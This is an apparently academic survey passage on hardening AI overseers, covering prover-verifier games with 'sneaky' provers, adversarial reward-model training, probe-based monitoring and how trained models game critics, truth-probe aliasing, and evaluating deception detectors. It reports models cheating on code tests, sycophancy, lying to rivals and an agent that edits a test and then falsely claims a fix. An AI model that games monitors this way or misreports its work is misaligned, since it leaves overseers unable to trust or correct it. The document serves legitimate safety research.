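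Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound arrangements, provided the verifier can represent one. The verifier must also commit before seeing the problem. Otherwise, it could pick a strategy that gives the right answer to that one problem and ignores the prover. If the verifier and prover commit at the same time, a sound arrangement is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover gains nothing by sending useful ones.

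Developers freeze an overseer before they train or run other models against it, so a deployed overseer is like the verifier in a prover-verifier game where the verifier commits first. Training a new adversary against a frozen overseer in each round imitates this order. Finding the exact solution would require computing the prover's response to every possible change in the verifier, which usually takes too much computation.

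Anil and colleagues instead alternated ordinary updates and tested the frozen verifier afterward. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image, but could look at only part of the image. The prover's message told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimized the messages directly. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of them. (The paper's table calls these figures precision, but they must be the share of false claims rejected, since a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.)

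### The dishonest prover needs more steps

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to GPT-4-family language models solving grade-school maths problems. One prover played two roles, depending on its prompt. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. The researchers used the known final answers to label solutions as correct or incorrect.

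In each round, they trained a new verifier from scratch on solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then reset the prover to its starting weights and trained it against this verifier. The old solutions serve the same purpose as the pools of earlier answers used with discriminators.

The dishonest prover needed more training steps in later rounds to make its wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. This may have been because the two roles shared weights and interfered with each other, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate dishonest provers with three different rewards, including two that the verifier's training hadn't used. These adversaries also needed more steps in later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps.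 When it had a thousandth, two of the three still worked until round 4.

The prover's reward strongly affected the verifier. In one variant, the prover received a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, however convincing the solution was. With this reward, the number of steps no longer rose consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize dishonest solutions without checking the maths. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier the same size as the prover didn't become more robust.

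People also judged solutions within a 45-second limit. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions longer and harder to judge. With the verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, even though the prover had become much better at maths.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. They attribute the loss to asking one model to find the answer and write a checkable argument at the same time, so they split the work:

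1. Train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it.
2. Train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution as a convincing argument for the same answer.
3. Train a dishonest translator to argue for wrong answers. It receives the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem in order to avoid it.
4. Train a verifier on arguments from both translators, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

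They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for the solver and the translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. As in the earlier work, the dishonest translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first.

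The comparison with the single prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover had to write its argument without reasoning first. Kim and Lee note that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They didn't test whether people find the translated arguments easier to check, though the arguments generally became shorter and better structured. Accuracy also measures only the answers, and the translator faithfully repeats the 43% that the solver gets wrong, so the verifier still has to reject those.

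Separating the two jobs also means that a translated argument may show the verifier that an answer is correct without showing how the solver found it. That is enough for a maths problem, but not for an overseer that is supposed to detect a model's actual reasons for an action.

### Errors that survive the search

When an adversary stops finding errors, the overseer has been tested only on answers that the adversary could produce. If none of 1,000 answers from an adversary fools the overseer, the overseer probably misjudges fewer than 0.3% of the answers that this adversary writes. A later model may write a kind of answer that the adversary never tried, and training that model can make such answers common. Concept erasure has the same problem, since the concept remained readable after the adversary had failed to find it.

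An overseer looks stronger than it is if the adversary searches too little. Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training looked much more effective when they replaced their full search with one about a sixteenth the size, which tried 64 candidates per step for 128 steps. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can stay frozen because the Hacker put it under more pressure than ordinary training would. But their final model had a KL penalty half as strong as the Hacker's, so it may have been able to move further from normal text.

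Two reward models trained on the same preferences can both overrate long or flattering answers. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary is then not rewarded for finding these answers, and they acknowledge that their method can miss errors shared by all its reward models. Beigi and colleagues think this explains why the method did less well in their comparison. Attacks on one of the reward models often failed on another, which seems to suggest that different models have different weaknesses. In some cases, however, the adversary had been trained to get a low score from the second model, so these failures were expected.

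More search can't correct a systematic error in the labels. If people preferred flattering answers in the original comparisons, methods based on preference data treat flattery as quality unless a separate check catches it. In the maths experiments, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if the argument contains a mistake, so the verifier can learn to accept bad arguments. Questions that nobody can answer reliably may have no labels at all. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that verifiers might generalize from problems with known answers, but they trained on only one data set and didn't test this.

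### How far robustness transfers

Hardened overseers resist some adversaries that they never trained against. Provers with new rewards took longer to fool the maths verifiers, and the reward models that Tamber and colleagues trained failed only after more language-model edits. The most relevant new adversaries are the language models later trained on the hardened rewards, since nobody built them to resemble the original attack. In all three studies of reward models, these language models gamed the reward less or gave better answers.

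Beigi and colleagues tested whether Auditors trained on one task worked on another. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on excessive length detected the other problem with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to their performance on their own task. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code was weaker, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The effect on later training followed the same pattern. An Auditor trained only on length reduced sycophancy from 72% to 42%, but one trained only on sycophancy reduced cheating on code only from 61% to 48%.

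Robustness therefore seems to extend to attacks that leave similar traces in the text or the activations, so training against several different kinds of attack is better than searching longer for one kind, as the results on edits and inserted sentences also suggest. Larger overseers aren't necessarily safer. Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which another group had trained on 26 million comparisons. Inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models got larger, while the 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted edits best.

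Exploits can also spread between tasks. When a Hacker was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%. An overseer that misses cheating in one area could therefore let bad behaviour develop in areas its adversary never searched.

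## Testing whether the critic was satisfied or gamed

The critic's final score can't show whether training worked, because training optimized the main model to improve that score. A test needs evidence that wasn't used in training. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Failure it reveals | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training, set aside data, critics and a behavioural measure | Overfitting to the training examples or to one critic | Flaws that the reserved data share with the training data |
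| 2. Train fresh attackers on the finished, frozen model | A critic that lagged behind the main model | Information that this type of attacker can't use |
| 3. Raise the attackers' capacity and vary their type | Nonlinear encodings | Encodings that no tested attacker can learn from the available data |
| 4. Try other layers and shifted contexts | A concept that moved, or a result that holds only on familiar data | Contexts that nobody thought to try |
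| 5. Measure behaviour without the critic | Gaming | Bad behaviour that the test doesn't trigger or the judge doesn't recognize |
| 6. Measure lost utility | Apparent success through general damage | Damage to abilities outside the test |
| 7. Repeat everything with new random seeds | A lucky run | A flaw common to all runs |

### Reserving the data

The final test examples should not be used to train the main model, choose a checkpoint or tune the attackers. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove patients' sex from representations of chest X-rays. They reserved a tenth of their data for the probes and a separate fifth for the final test.

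The way the data are split also affects the attacker's accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg took their gender and age data from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If one person's tweets appear in both the attacker's training set and its test set, the attacker can learn to recognize that person's habits without learning anything general about gender. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), testing on users who were not in the training set. After adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, compared with 58.5% and 57.3% in the original study. Their training set was also somewhat smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

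### How many examples the test needs

If an attacker only guesses at a balanced binary concept, its accuracy on n examples has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 10,000 examples this is 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is 12 standard errors above chance and clearly shows leakage. With 100 examples it is 5 points, and guessing gives 56% or more about one time in seven.

Showing that little leakage remains also takes a lot of data. If an attacker gets 50% on 100 examples, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing that range to one point on either side takes about 9,600 examples.

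Parikh and colleagues therefore require the upper end of the AUROC's confidence interval to be at most 0.55. In one test, they used attackers to predict patients' sex from the final scores of models that detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. The strongest attackers had almost the same AUROC for both conditions, between 0.510 and 0.516. All three lung models passed, with upper limits of 0.540 to 0.545, but all three heart models narrowly failed, with upper limits of 0.557 to 0.559. Enlarged hearts were rarer in the data, which probably made the heart models' intervals wider.

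Treating related examples as independent is a common mistake that makes such intervals too narrow. Barrett and colleagues also tested their gender attacker on 49,600 tweets by 100 other authors, where it reached 52.6% accuracy. If the tweets were independent, this would be more than 11 standard errors above chance. But if the attacker tends to get all of an author's tweets right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the result is indistinguishable from chance. Resampling by author instead of by tweet gives a more accurate interval.

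The other mistake is to try many attackers and report the best one without a correction. On 100 examples, the best of ten attackers guessing independently at random averages about 58% accuracy. One can choose the attacker on separate data and test it once, or widen the confidence intervals to account for the number of attackers, as Parikh and colleagues did.

Fano's inequality converts accuracy into information. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, an attacker with accuracy a proves that the representation contains at least

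1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits about the concept. An accuracy of 56% implies at least 0.01 bits, and 63.1%, the worst leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's main adversarial runs, implies at least 0.05. Here a is the true accuracy, so a cautious estimate uses the lower end of the confidence interval. For 56% on 10,000 independent examples, that is 55%, or 0.007 bits.

Such small amounts can still matter. If an attacker is 56% accurate on single tweets and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by one author is right almost 90% of the time.

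### Fresh attackers and their controls

A fresh attacker needs two controls. First, it should find the concept in the main model as it was before training against the critic. If it can't, its failure on the trained model isn't evidence that the concept was removed. Second, it should fail when the concept labels are shuffled. Barrett and colleagues' attackers scored between 49.5% and 50.3% on shuffled labels, so their test didn't show leakage where there was none.

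Researchers should then train larger attackers until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. A larger attacker also needs more training examples, because it may memorize a small training set. If accuracy is still rising with more data, the measured leakage is only a lower bound.

Parikh and colleagues show why one type of attacker isn't enough. Their single-seed comparison of 51 set-ups included a method that expanded X-ray representations with random nonlinear features and then applied LEACE. Linear probes performed near chance, but the strongest probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. Another method, which added random noise to the representation, passed when attackers saw one noisy copy per image but failed when they could combine several. The test should therefore give attackers everything a real attacker could collect, including the task label if it will be available.

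### Other layers and contexts

Attackers should also read layers the critic didn't, since a concept hard to read at one layer can become readable again at a later one. Results from new contexts are harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues applied their attackers to other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, and accuracy mostly fell to about 50%. They concluded that the original leakage consisted of accidental patterns in one sample and wouldn't bias the model's decisions on new data.

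That conclusion goes too far. The accuracy of Barrett and colleagues' attacker also fell on the network trained without an adversary, from 67.9% for age to about 50% or 51% on other data, even though nobody had tried to remove age from that network. This shows that these attackers transfer badly, but a new attacker trained on blogs might still predict age from their representations, so both tests are worth running. Barrett and colleagues also didn't revisit race, which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker could still predict on unseen tweets.

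Erasure that succeeds on one population can also fail when the population changes. Suppose a model represents sick and healthy patients differently, but its representations have the same overall distribution for men and women. If the disease then becomes more common among men, more men will have the "sick" representation, and the two distributions will no longer match. When Parikh and colleagues simulated such shifts without changing the trained model, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

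### Behaviour and utility

The behavioural measure should come from a source that didn't supply the critic's labels, such as an exact check, human ratings or a different judge model. This measure and the probes can give different results. When Parikh and colleagues used gradient reversal on the lung task, the gap between the rates of positive predictions for men and women was 0.069, smaller than the 0.147 for ordinary training in their main experiments, but probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.95.

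Such a gap can also shrink because the model has become worse at its task. As a control, Parikh and colleagues included a network that gives every patient the same output. It passed their leakage test, although its diagnostic AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* addressed this by choosing only among checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average utility on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. But an average can hide a larger loss on one test. The Mistral model trained with DPO met the limit even though its maths score fell by about 8%, from 0.39 to 0.36. The three tests also didn't cover harmful prompts, and many of the probe-trained models' answers to those had turned into broken text. A better set of tests would include harmless questions on subjects closely related to the harmful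 prompts.

When the concept and the task are correlated, erasing the concept should make the classifier less accurate, so a very small loss is suspicious. Suppose the concept is group membership, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other have a disease. If a classifier gives both groups positive predictions equally often, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 60%, the difference between 80% and 20%. If someone reports complete erasure and an error rate of 10% in each group, the errors add up to only 20%, so the classifier must still be treating the groups differently in a way the attackers failed to detect.

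### Repeating the run

Each repetition should retrain the main model as well as the attackers. Barrett and colleagues trained ten attackers on different halves of their data, which shows the variation among attackers but not among encoders.

A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. If three runs out of three succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% at the same level takes 29 successes in a row. Few projects can train a large model that many times, but they can at least report every run instead of only the best one.

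### Reading the results together

The next table combines three results, all measured on reserved examples. "Detects" means that a critic or attacker can still recognize the unwanted concept.

| Training critic | Fresh attacker | Behaviour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Detects | Unchanged | The main model gamed the critic. |
| Detects nothing | Detects | Improved | For erasure, this is a failure. For monitoring, it is the wanted result. |
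| Detects nothing | Detects nothing | Improved | For erasure, this is the best result, within the limits of the attackers. For monitoring, the auditor has lost a tool. |
| Detects nothing | Detects nothing | Unchanged | The concept may be hidden from every attacker, the behaviour may not depend on it, or the labels may be wrong. |
| Detects | Detects | Unchanged | Training has had little effect. The critic's weight may be too low. |
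| Detects | Detects | Improved | The behaviour changed while the concept stayed readable. Check whether utility fell. |
| Detects | Detects nothing | Either | The fresh attacker is probably undertrained. Fix the test first. |

The language models trained against frozen probes come closest to the first row. With updated probes, behaviour improved and new probes could still detect harmfulness. This is the desired result for monitoring, even if the training critic no longer detects harmfulness. Developers should decide before training whether they want to remove the concept or only stop it from affecting behaviour.

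The fourth row is the most worrying for monitoring because the bad behaviour continues and none of the available probes can detect it. An auditor should still check what the probes' labels measure before concluding that the model has hidden something.

### A truth probe that measured something else

A probe can learn a different property from the one its developer intended, even when every label is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite.

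Suppose an auditor fits a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true bit is always the answer the model is expected to give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer get the same labels and are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer add up to 1 on these conversations.

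Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

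The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, a model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against copying, but no model in this version lied reliably.

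Reading a bit with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the second probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the tested strengths. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the probe failures other researchers have reported.

### New probes can mislead too

Aliasing complicates the advice to train fresh attackers. Jayabahu gave an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and for each instruction fitted a new truth probe on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe, fitted under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one instruction, the new probe and the frozen one both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals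 the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

A large change between new probes can therefore come from the fitting rather than the model. Frozen probes can also mislead. When Jayabahu transferred frozen probes from the stated bit to the inferred one, some scored as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. It is best to report both kinds, and to fit the new probes on examples where the possible meanings of the label give different answers.

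The behavioural measure needs a similar check. Two other models in the game each gave rivals the same answer every time. Because both bits were equally common, that answer was false about half the time, so the models appeared to lie about half the time. Reporting the rate of lies separately for each true answer reveals this pattern.

### Why certain examples of deception are scarce

Jayabahu's remedy needs examples of deception with reliable labels. In the game, the secret bit provides the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have reliably labeled examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons.

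A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a reflex to the name. To distinguish this reflex from strategy, researchers have to vary what the user seems to know or believe and see whether the model adapts.

Many tests ask a model to role-play in a fictional situation that encourages lying. One prompt from the MASK honesty test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asked it about a possible breach. The model lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked directly, larger and newer models mostly found MASK prompts less plausible than real users' prompts, although the question itself may have made them suspicious. MASK was also the test on which training against probes improved honesty, so part of that improvement could come from the model playing along with fiction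 less often.

A prompt can change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts what the model said in another context isn't necessarily a lie, though researchers often label it as one. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. They think it probably believed the prompt.

Wrong labels limit what any evaluation can show. Suppose 20% of the examples labelled deceptive are really harmless role-play, and a perfect detector of deception scores them like honest answers. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If every example labelled deceptive is set in fiction and no honest one is, a detector of fiction gets an AUROC of 1. Collecting more examples of the same kind won't fix either problem.

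Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, but find none sufficient on its own. A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They could use the model's written reasoning as a source of labels, but they would label any deception that doesn't appear in that reasoning as honest. They could train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it, but they would have to check that the model had adopted the belief, which is difficult if the model now hides it. A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception.

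They are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If a coding agent edits a test to make it pass, then reports that it fixed the bug, the record of its edits proves that the report is false. The record doesn't prove that the agent meant to mislead, since training may have rewarded reports of success.
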